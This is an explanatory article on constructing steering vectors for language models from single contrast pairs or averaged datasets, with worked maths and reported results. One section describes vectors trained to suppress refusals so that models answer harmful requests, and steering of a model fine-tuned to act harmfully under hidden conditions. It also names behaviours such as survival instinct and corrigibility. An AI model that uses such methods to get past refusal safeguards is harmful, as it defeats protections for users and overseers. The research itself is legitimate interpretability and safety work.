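# Constructing Steering Vectors from Multiple Prompts or Datasets in Language Models

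## What a steering vector is and how its effect is measured

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely in the output. The prompt and the model's trained parameters don't change. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) give a typical example with Meta's chat model Llama 2. They told the model that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model called the diet a great idea. When they subtracted the vector, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and calories.

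To build a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, records its internal state for each, and subtracts the second set of states from the first. A single pair of texts is enough, though most work now uses a dataset of dozens or hundreds. Either way, the method takes little computing time. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor per vector, while fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour, took ten minutes on two.

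### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Braun (2025) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model's tokenizer splits the input into tokens and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. A table learned in training then turns each number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from one token's position to another, and a small network then processes every position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities,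 and the program picks a next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which much of the steering literature uses, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations.

Steering can work by simply adding a vector to these activations because each layer also works by addition. It computes an output from the vector it receives, then adds that output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running total of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes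 it. Later layers therefore receive a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer in the same way they receive the output of any earlier layer.

### The intervention

In symbols, steering is one line:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation at some layer and position, v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, and c is the coefficient, a single number. The model continues its computation from h′. Besides v, the experimenter has to choose the layer, the position and the coefficient.

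The choice of layer determines when in the model's computation the vector is added. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, offer a loose rationale for choosing one: layers differ in how abstract their contents are, and steering should work best where that level matches the behaviour. In practice, researchers try many layers and keep the best one. Tan and colleagues chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for a larger Qwen model, and found the best layer very stable across datasets. Panickssery and colleagues also chose layer 13. But in GPT-2-XL, an older model, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, found that a vector for the topic of weddings worked even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened at later layers. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues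 (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, report that in newer models the best layer often changes with the behaviour and the model, so layer 13 is probably not a good default beyond Llama 2. A full search in their setup covers 22 layers and 5 coefficients, or 110 steered runs per behaviour.

A steering vector directly changes the model's activations only at the token positions where it is added, but it can affect all the text after them because attention passes information forward. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it acts on each new token of the answer. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position, which is enough when the answer is a single letter.

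A positive coefficient c pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. The strength of the push depends on the size of c multiplied by the length of v, so a coefficient of 2 in one experiment may push far harder than a coefficient of 5 in another. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients lowered the quality of free text, as judged by both another language model and human readers, so they restricted the range they used. Braun suggests this might happen because a large enough push moves the activation outside the range that later layers received in training, which makes their output incoherent.

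### One direction per behaviour

The formula adds the same v to every input. This makes sense only if a behaviour such as sycophancy, refusal or cheerfulness corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in activation space, so that moving along it increases the behaviour whatever the conversation is about. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun distinguishes a weak form, in which some features of text have approximately such a direction, from a strong form, in which nearly all do. The weak form has considerable support. Many experiments have found single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and pushing activations along them changes the output accordingly. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for current language models.

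Part of the difficulty is that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. If a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so a push along one also moves others. They argue that the result of steering depends on how the other concepts combine in the particular input, so it can vary between inputs even when v is well aligned with its target. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that for corrigibility, the willingness to accept modification, the displacements that a non-linear method assigned to individual activations fell into several clusters of directions, which a single vector has to compromise between.

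According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested five traits in two models, geometrically different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the direction in which the model represents the concept. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to change the output, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use v as evidence about what the model represents.

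### Contrast pairs and cosine similarity

To find a candidate direction, researchers use contrast pairs, which are two prompts or completions that are as alike as possible except that only one shows the target behaviour. Turner and colleagues used pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, such as one asking whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They appended the letter of the consenting answer to one copy of the question and the letter of the refusing answer to the other. Subtracting the activation for the negative member of a pair from the activation for the positive member gives the activation difference. The subtraction should largely cancel whatever the two texts share, leaving the behaviour and anything else that differed, such as the answer letters.

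One activation difference can already serve as v, and the average over many of them is the mean difference, the most common choice. Different pairs for the same behaviour give different arrows, however, and one needs a way to say how far apart they point. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

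The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Their cosine similarity is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The dot product of a and (−4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are perpendicular, and moving along one does not change the position along the other. The cosine similarity of a and (−3, −4) is −1 because they point in opposite directions. For a and (6, 8), it is 1 because they point in the same direction and cosine similarity ignores length, even though (6, 8) is twice as long.

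Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096). A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far from chance for random directions, although it would look like poor agreement in two dimensions. Real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, however, so unrelated activations can be more similar than random directions are.

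### The change in the logit difference

The simplest way to test a vector is with multiple-choice questions that were not used to build it. Braun gives an example for myopic reward, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The prompt offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now, and ends with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be the letter. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, here B, minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering on that question is the change in this difference when the vector is applied.

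Suppose the logits are 14 for A and 12 for B without steering, and 13 and 14 with steering. The difference, B minus A, rises from −2 to +1, so the effect is +3. B's share of the probability between the two options rises from about 12% to about 73%. Tan and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because softmax is nonlinear, and the logit difference should respond more nearly in proportion to a change in the activations. They also repeat the measurement at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line through the averages. The slope, which they call steerability, is the change in logit difference per unit of c. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) still uses this slope, on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

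The measure is exact and quick, and nobody has to interpret the answer, but it covers only one token. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a vector could score well on it while making longer text less fluent, which they did not test. Hundia and colleagues have evidence that conclusions from multiple-choice tests may not hold for free text. In some multiple-choice datasets, they could predict whether steering would succeed on an input from its activation's position along the steering direction, but in free text the same prediction was inconsistent across behaviours and models.

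### A judge's score of free text

For longer answers, researchers let the steered model write freely and have a second language model, the judge, grade the result. Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions and asked GPT-4 to rate each reply from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it showed. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses a fairly typical judge prompt. The judge receives the behaviour's name and description, the question and the reply, and gives a score from 0 to 10 based only on the presence of the behaviour, ignoring factual correctness.

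A score of that kind can be high for a reply that shows the behaviour strongly but is useless. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore scores the presence of the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency of the text separately. In tests with a single combined question, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. Without a fluency score, a model could score well with on-topic fragments that people would find incoherent.

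*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same scheme, with 0, 1 or 2 points on each scale. It combines the scores by their harmonic mean and sets the result to zero if any score is zero. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 instead of the 1.33 that an ordinary average would give. Yang and colleagues also found that side effects generally grow along with the intended effect as steering gets stronger, so a behaviour score is hard to interpret without a quality score.

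The judge's reliability depends on the task. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on whether the model had refused a request in 248 of 250 replies, and both disagreements were over whether a refusal was partial or full. Refusals are easy to recognise, but it is harder to establish agreement on whether a reply deserves a 4 or a 6 for sycophancy.

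### What an average can hide

Papers usually report both measures as averages over a test set. The table below shows five invented questions for a vector intended to make a model more short-sighted. Each number is the logit of the short-sighted answer minus the logit of the patient answer.

| Test question | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars today or 100 next week | −1.0 | 3.0 | +4.0 |
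| One biscuit now or three after lunch | 0.5 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| A small bonus this month or a large one next year | −2.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Sell the young tree or harvest its fruit for a decade | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| A short break now or Friday afternoon off | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | 1.2 | +1.4 |

Although the average change was +1.4, the vector made the model more patient on the tree and break inputs, the opposite of the intended effect. A test input on which the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour is called an anti-steerable example. The term comes from Tan and colleagues, who found such inputs for every behaviour they studied. They classify an input by the sign of its slope over several coefficients, while Braun checks whether the logit difference falls at one fixed coefficient.

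Two of the five questions here (40%) are anti-steerable. A different vector that raised every logit difference by 1.4 would have the same average but no anti-steerable examples, so readers need both the average and the share of anti-steerable examples to tell the two vectors apart. Counting answers would not reveal the difference, because the model gives the short-sighted answer to three questions both before and after steering, though not to the same three.

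A researcher can search over layers, positions and coefficients until these figures stop improving. At a given layer, though, changing the coefficient c can only lengthen, shorten or reverse v. If v points in the wrong direction for a large share of the inputs, no value of c can fix this. The direction of v depends on the texts used to compute it and on the calculation that turns their activations into a single vector.

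## Taking the direction from a single prompt pair

A single contrast pair is the least text that can define a steering direction. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, needs only one such pair, with no training or dataset. They found most of their working pairs in under ten minutes each.

### The procedure

The two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens. GPT-2-XL's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the experimenter pads "Love" with a space before subtracting the activations for "Hate". Without the padding, the second position would contain only the negated activation for "ate".

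The experimenter then runs the model on each prompt separately, records the activations entering one chosen layer, and subtracts them position by position:

vᵢ = hᵢ(Love) − hᵢ(Hate)

Here i is the token position. The result is a short sequence of vectors, one per position, whereas most later methods produce a single vector.

Finally, the experimenter runs the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, multiplies each vᵢ by the coefficient c, and adds it at position i, counting from the start of the prompt. If the prompt is "I hate you because", the activation for "I" receives c × ("Love" − "H"), and the activation for "hate" receives c × (space − "ate"). The model then generates text as usual, and the vector affects the new words only through attention. GPT-2-XL continued this prompt with an insult without steering, but with the vector it wrote that the other person was beautiful.

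Both prompts in the pair matter. Turner and colleagues report that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" failed, and the model went on insulting the reader. The activation for "Love" presumably contains much that the model would compute for almost any short text, and a large coefficient multiplies all of it. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" removes much of this common part.

The group added its vectors at the front of the prompt. Adding them at later positions had a stronger effect, but changing the last position reliably broke the reply's syntax.

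For the pair "Anger" and "Calm", the group used a coefficient of 10 at layer 20, which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. They estimate that the vector made up about 90% of what later layers received at that position. A random vector as long as the unscaled difference had little visible effect on the text, so the result depends on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

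### Results on topic, toxicity and sentiment

In the best-known result, the prompt pair was "weddings" and a blank space, and a reply counted as a success if it contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's replies succeeded, compared with about 2% without steering. The appendix describes what appears to be the same test, with 40-token replies to a single opening, "I went up to my friend and said". The researchers chose this opening because it gave the model a chance to bring up weddings, so the 90% figure probably overstates the method's effect somewhat. On other topics, with one-word prompts and GPT-3.5 as the judge, steering made replies relevant 5 to 20% more often, except on art.

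The wedding vector also seems to have had little effect on how well the model predicted unrelated text. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. With the vector, perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value on wedding-related sentences and was 0.994 of normal on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead lowered perplexity about as much on wedding-related sentences, to 0.890, but raised it to 1.132 on the others.

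The 2024 revision added experiments on two larger models, Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion), all using the love–hate pair. To test toxicity, the models continued 1,000 prompts from a standard collection, and an automatic service scored the text. To test sentiment, they continued film reviews, and a classifier checked whether each continuation had the opposite sentiment to the review.

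| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | .134 | .112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | .114 | .108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | .445 | .564 | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | .417 | .669 | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | .175 | .432 | 9.0 → 24.2 |
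| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | .138 | .268 | 5.8 → 8.6 |

The toxicity score fell by about 16% for OPT and 5% for LLaMA-3. The sentiment effects were larger, but in three of the four cases disfluency more than doubled.

Turner and colleagues reused baselines from an earlier paper, which used different sampling settings. If the unsteered OPT toxicity of .134 is one of these baselines, part of the drop may come from the sampling rather than the vector. The results were competitive at the time for a method that needs so little compute. They show that one pair can work, but they don't establish how often a new pair will.

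### The choice of pairs and settings

Turner and colleagues openly report that they found their demonstrations by trying contrast pairs until they had some that worked. For each pair, they searched over layers, usually between 6 and 24, and coefficients, usually between 3 and 20. They generated three replies with steering and three without, and printed the pair they found most compelling. Of the twelve vectors they thought showed something distinct, they dropped one because its first three replies were unimpressive.

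Printing only the best of three replies makes an unreliable vector look fairly dependable. If a vector gives a striking reply one time in three, the chance that at least one of three replies is striking is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

More seriously, the group does not report how many pairs it tried and abandoned. Eleven successes in fifteen attempts would suggest a much more reliable method than eleven in two hundred. The group does report some failures. One vector, for an instruction to follow the word "goose" with a scream, turned the text into nonsense. The group also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and did not find one, though the model may simply have been too poor at French.

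A replication on Llama-1-13B gives a rough idea of how well hand-picked pairs transfer between models. Of five pairs that had worked on GPT-2-XL, two worked again (love and hate, and intent to praise or hurt). The three that failed were the anger pair, a pair placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one meant to stop talk of people getting hurt. All five runs used the layer numbers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, but Llama-1-13B has fewer layers, so the failures could come from the settings as easily as from the pairs.

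### What else one activation difference contains

Even with ideal settings, a single subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two prompts. One can write the activation difference as

d = b + e

where b is what all pairs for the behaviour have in common and e is whatever is peculiar to this pair. The experimenter sees only d.

Consider two plausible pairs for sycophancy, both invented here for illustration.

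| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | "What a brilliant plan!" | "You are right about the tides." |
| Negative prompt | "This plan will lose money." | "You are wrong about the tides." |
| Topic | Money, in the negative prompt only | The same in both |
| Wording | Excited against flat | The same except for one word |
| Length | Four words against five | Equal |
| Token identity | Nearly every token differs | "right" against "wrong" |
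| Position | Unrelated words line up | Matching words line up |

A vector from pair 1 would probably make the model more excitable and less inclined to mention money. Asked about a holiday, the model might add exclamation marks and leave out the cost, which has little to do with flattering the user. Pair 2 has only one contrast, between being right and being wrong. Its vector could make the model tell people they are correct when they haven't asked. It also doesn't distinguish flattery from honest agreement with a user who is right about tides.

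The pairs also differ in how their tokens line up. In pair 2, both prompts begin with "You are", and the difference there is exactly zero because a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it. The contrast begins at "right" and "wrong", and attention carries it into "about the tides". In pair 1, the subtraction pairs "brilliant" with "will" and "plan" with "lose".

Two such vectors can point in quite different directions. For example, suppose activations are three-dimensional and the behaviour contributes b = (3, 0, 0) to both differences. If pair 1 also adds 4 along the second axis and pair 2 adds 4 along the third, the differences are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with b, but their similarity to each other is only 0.36.

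Similar extras appear in real output. One of the pairs from Turner and colleagues was "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and the same sentence without "NEVER". When they applied the vector to a story in which a rock flies towards a child, the model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". The output picked up the prompt's wording, but showed only a garbled version of the intended behaviour, which was to steer the story away from injury. The group also suggests using a setting that penalises repetition when words from the contrast pair appear too often in the reply.

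To test whether the anger vector was only inserting the word "Anger", Turner and colleagues took the model's initial vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. This had at most a very small effect, so most of the anger vector's effect must come from what the earlier layers computed from the words.

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, tried to break down the anger and wedding vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can often describe these directions, called features, in plain terms. A single anger feature steered GPT-2-XL better than the original anger vector, without a trade-off between the measures the paper used. The results for the wedding vector were less clear. Keeping only the features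 that were obviously about weddings made it notably worse, but removing the clearly irrelevant ones improved it. The original vector therefore probably contained some features that didn't help and some useful ones that weren't obviously about weddings.

This decomposition is suggestive at best. According to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, the technique can give misleading results because a steering vector, as a difference between two activations, is unlike the ordinary activations the autoencoder learns from. A steering vector can also have a meaningful negative component along a feature, which the autoencoder cannot represent. The improvement in steering that Conmy and Nanda found is better evidence of unwanted content than the list of features is, because it doesn't depend on the feature labels being right.

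### Changing the pair or its wording

If a single pair contains this much incidental material, small changes in wording should change the result, as they did in the early work on GPT-2-XL. The capitalised pair "Anger" and "Calm" made replies angry at a coefficient of 10, while the lowercase pair had little effect at the same coefficient. The lowercase vector was not unusually short, so length does not explain the difference. Slight rewordings of the Eiffel Tower pair also worked much less well, and the researchers could not explain why.

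An independent researcher later tested the wedding example more systematically, using alternative pairs written by ChatGPT and keeping the padding and coefficient the same. GPT-3 scored how likely each reply was to be about weddings. Which pairs worked well was hard to guess. "Wedding Planning Adventures" was among the best, while "Wedding traditions I love" did poorly. The ranking also depended on the text the model had to continue, and a pair that did very well on one opening did badly on another. The average of the three best vectors did better than any of the three alone, which is early evidence for averaging over many prompt pairs.

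Braun tested the effect of wording in a larger and better controlled experiment, though not on single pairs. Braun put the same examples into seven prompt formats and computed one vector per format from 250 examples. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so the two most different formats gave almost perpendicular directions. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also reported that vectors from different formats often pointed in different directions. Since each vector averages over hundreds of examples, the differences should come mainly from the format and not from the quirks of any one question, whereas a vector from a single pair is affected by both.

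This result is harder to interpret because the formats did about equally well. Braun found that all seven moved the average logit difference in the intended direction and that none was consistently best. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one format tended to be easy to steer with all of them. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore not enough to show that either is bad, but it does show that the wording helped determine the direction.

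Panickssery and colleagues argue that Activation Addition does not work consistently for different behaviours and is not robust to different prompts, so they use hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce the noise. This criticism comes partly from one of the method's inventors, Turner, who is an author of both papers. They make it in their review of earlier work, without an experiment comparing one pair with many. The failures above support it, but they are mostly anecdotes, and none of these tests draws a large random sample of single pairs for one behaviour and reports the full range of effects.

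Panickssery and colleagues also say that the method had only been tested on GPT-2-XL. That is true of the first version, but the 2024 revision also covers GPT-J, Llama-1, OPT and LLaMA-3. The revision does less to answer the complaint about different prompts, because its measurements on OPT and LLaMA-3 all use the love–hate pair. They show that one well-chosen pair transfers to new models, but not that an arbitrary pair would work.

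### Optimising a vector on one example

The problems with a single-pair vector may come from the subtraction rather than the number of examples. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) use a single training example but find the vector v by gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train a model's parameters. They keep the parameters fixed and adjust only v.

The experimenter picks a prompt x and a target reply y. In what Dunefsky and Cohan call promotion steering, the search looks for the v that makes this reply most probable:

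maximise over v: Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; v)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, and P is the probability that the model gives it when v is added to the activations. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each entry of v would change the sum, then adjusts v accordingly. Suppression steering instead makes an unwanted reply less probable, and a mixed form does both. No negative prompt is necessary, so v doesn't pick up incidental differences in topic or length between two prompts. The optimization reinforces a component of v only if it helps produce the target.

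Such vectors can generalise surprisingly well. One test used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions under some conditions and harmless ones under others. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on one prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector changed the choice on 93.4% of the test prompts where the model normally chose the harmless action, and subtracting it changed the choice on 83.4% of those where it normally chose the harmful one. Subtracting the vector on the normally harmless prompts and adding it on the normally harmful ones should have changed nothing, but changed the choice on 1.1% and 15.9% of them, respectively. The test's creators had earlier tried a contrastive vector built only from prompts with good behaviour, but both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices.

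This case matters because someone who doesn't know which inputs trigger the bad behaviour can't collect examples of it for a contrast dataset. But these figures are for the best vector on one fine-tuned model. Other vectors did worse, depending on the training example, although the median longer vector also performed well.

The spread was much wider in a test of refusal on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors, half by promotion and half by suppression, to stop the model refusing harmful requests. With the best vector, the model answered 96.9% of the requests in a standard test set, but only three of the 24 vectors exceeded 70%. The other training settings were the same, so much of this variation probably comes from the example used to train each vector.

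It may be possible to weed out the poor vectors beforehand. For Llama-3.1-8B, Dunefsky and Cohan trained one vector, adjusted its strength by reading replies to a handful of validation prompts, and then reached 93.1% on the test set, compared with 30.0% from simply starting the model's reply with a compliant phrase. This is a practical way to use the method, but one example was enough only for the training, and choosing a good vector took several more.

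The objective itself is limited because it targets a particular string rather than a behaviour. When an experimenter starts Gemma's response with a false statement, such as that Einstein was best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. The optimised vectors removed such phrases, but the model still returned to the truth without announcing the correction. An averaged contrast vector had the same result, so the problem was not specific to gradient descent.

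A direction found by optimisation still depends on the example used to train it. Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity, even though they served the same purpose. In the refusal experiments, Dunefsky and Cohan could move gradually from one trained vector to another without worsening the objective, which suggests a large connected region of solutions rather than a single correct direction. Gradient descent removes what doesn't help produce the target reply, but training on one prompt provides no evidence of whether what remains would help on others.

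## Averaging over many prompt pairs

Averaging over many contrast pairs preserves the part of the activation difference that comes from the behaviour, while differences specific to each pair point in different directions and partly cancel. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this by using the mean difference over several hundred pairs as the steering vector.

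### Contrastive Activation Addition

Each pair consists of two copies of a two-option question that differ only in the answer letter at the end, as in the earlier example about slang. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from Anthropic's published test sets and had GPT-4 write the ones on hallucination and refusal.

The experimenter records the activation at the letter in one chosen layer for both copies, subtracts, and averages over all the questions:

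v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the i-th question, cᵢ⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, cᵢ⁻ is the other letter, and h is the activation at the answer letter. When the model answers a new question, the program adds c·v at every token position after the user's prompt.

The activation at a single answer letter can reflect the behaviour that the letter stands for, such as sycophancy, because attention brings in information from the question and both options. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after each letter. In one question, a user who described himself as a Sikh asked which of two statements about religion the model agreed with. After the letter for the flattering answer, the model wrote that, as a Sikh, it completely agreed, but after the other letter it wrote that many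 other paths can lead to spiritual fulfilment.

The answer letter also affects the activations. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, those for A and those for B always formed separate groups. Averaging can remove this effect. Suppose that ending on A instead of B adds a vector g to the activation difference, whatever the question. Each pair's difference then contains +g when the answer showing the behaviour is A and −g when it is B. If that answer is A in 55 of 100 pairs, the average contains (55 − 45)/100, or a tenth, of g. With an even split, g cancels out.

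### The results on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 2023 Llama 2 chat models. For each behaviour, they held back 50 questions and measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The figures below are for the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 13, without a special system prompt. The vectors all had the same length, so a coefficient of 1 shifts the model's activations by the same amount for each behaviour.

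| Behaviour | Pairs used for the vector | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

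For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the probability and subtracting it lowered the probability. The vector could also add to the effect of a prompt. A system prompt telling the model to be corrigible raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it further to 0.93. Steering had only a modest effect on general knowledge. On a two-option version of MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the vectors.

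Sycophancy is the exception, because both adding and subtracting the vector made the sycophantic answer less likely. With only 50 questions, the fall from 0.63 to 0.60 could be chance. If the change had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, its standard error would be about 0.03, as large as the fall itself. But the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, falling from 0.69 to 0.54 in one direction and 0.62 in the other, so it's probably safest to say that the vector failed to raise sycophancy on this test.

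For the smaller model, the free-text results partly reversed the multiple-choice results. GPT-4's rating of sycophancy in free text rose as intended, from 0.26 to 0.58 to 1.26, as the coefficient went from −1 to +1, though these scores are very low. For refusal, the multiple-choice effect did not carry over to free text. The probability of the refusing answer rose from 0.42 to 0.89 in the multiple-choice test, but the free-text rating stayed at about 4.6.

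None of the paper's twelve appendices varies the number of pairs, so these results don't isolate the effect of dataset size. CAA also differs from Activation Addition in the format of the pairs, where it adds the vector and the models tested, and any of these could explain better results. In the table, corrigibility had the fewest pairs and the widest range of scores, while sycophancy had 1,000 pairs and the narrowest range. But the behaviours also differ in many other ways, so the table can't replace a test that varies only the number of pairs.

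### What the average optimises

One can at least say in what sense the mean difference is a good choice. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which single vector v best turns each negative activation into its positive partner. They measure the error as the squared distance between the positive activation and the shifted negative one, averaged over all possible pairs. If d is the activation difference of a random pair and m is the true average of all such differences, this error splits into two parts:

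E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The choice of v affects only ‖m − v‖², which is zero when v = m. So the true mean difference is the best constant shift by this measure, whatever the distribution of the pairs. But a smaller distance between activations does not necessarily mean a better reply.

Im and Li also repeated the multiple-choice tests on Llama 2 7B Chat. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, which the averages do not show. The drop was 7 percentage points for choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, 44 for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. They attribute this to the objective, which covers moving negative activations but ignores the effect of v on activations that are already positive.

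The size of the corrigibility drop is hard to reconcile with the same vector's 86% average over all corrigibility questions. If both figures come from the same coefficient and the same questions, the model preferred the intended answer on at most about a third of them before steering. However, the direction of the effect is the same for every behaviour, and it is consistent with the anti-steerable examples other researchers have found.

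### How averaging reduces noise

In practice, the experimenter has n pairs and not the whole population, so the vector v is only an estimate of m. A simple statistical model shows how good an estimate it should be. Each activation difference is the true mean plus an error:

dᵢ = m + eᵢ

The errors average to zero over all possible pairs, and they are independent, so knowing the error of one pair says nothing about the next. Let σ² be the average squared length of an error. The noise ratio compares it with the squared length of the mean:

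r = σ² / ‖m‖²

When r is 1, a typical error is as long as m. When r is 10, it is about three times as long.

Averaging n differences gives v = m + ē, where ē is the average of the n errors. To find its squared length, one multiplies out the sum. There are n terms of the form ‖eᵢ‖², each σ² on average, and many cross terms eᵢ · eⱼ, each zero on average because the errors are independent. Dividing by n² leaves

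E‖ē‖² = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error that spreads over many of them is nearly perpendicular to m. By Pythagoras, v then has a squared length of about ‖m‖² + σ²/n, which is ‖m‖²(1 + r/n). The part of v that lies along m still has length ‖m‖. Dividing this by the length of v gives the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true mean:

cos(v, m) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n)

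For a single pair, n is 1 and the cosine is 1/√(1 + r). Two single-pair differences are even less similar to each other, because each has its own error. Their dot product is about ‖m‖² and each has length ‖m‖√(1 + r), so their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + r).

Suppose that a single activation difference has a cosine of 0.30 with the true mean. Then 1 + r = 1/0.30² = 11.1, so r is about 10.1, and two single differences have a cosine of only about 0.09 with each other. The formula gives these values for larger samples:

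| Pairs (n) | Cosine with m | Angle to m | Length of v relative to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 73° | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 24° | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 18° | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 6° | 1.005 |

The first ten pairs bring most of the improvement. Going from 100 to 1,000 pairs raises the cosine by only about 0.04.

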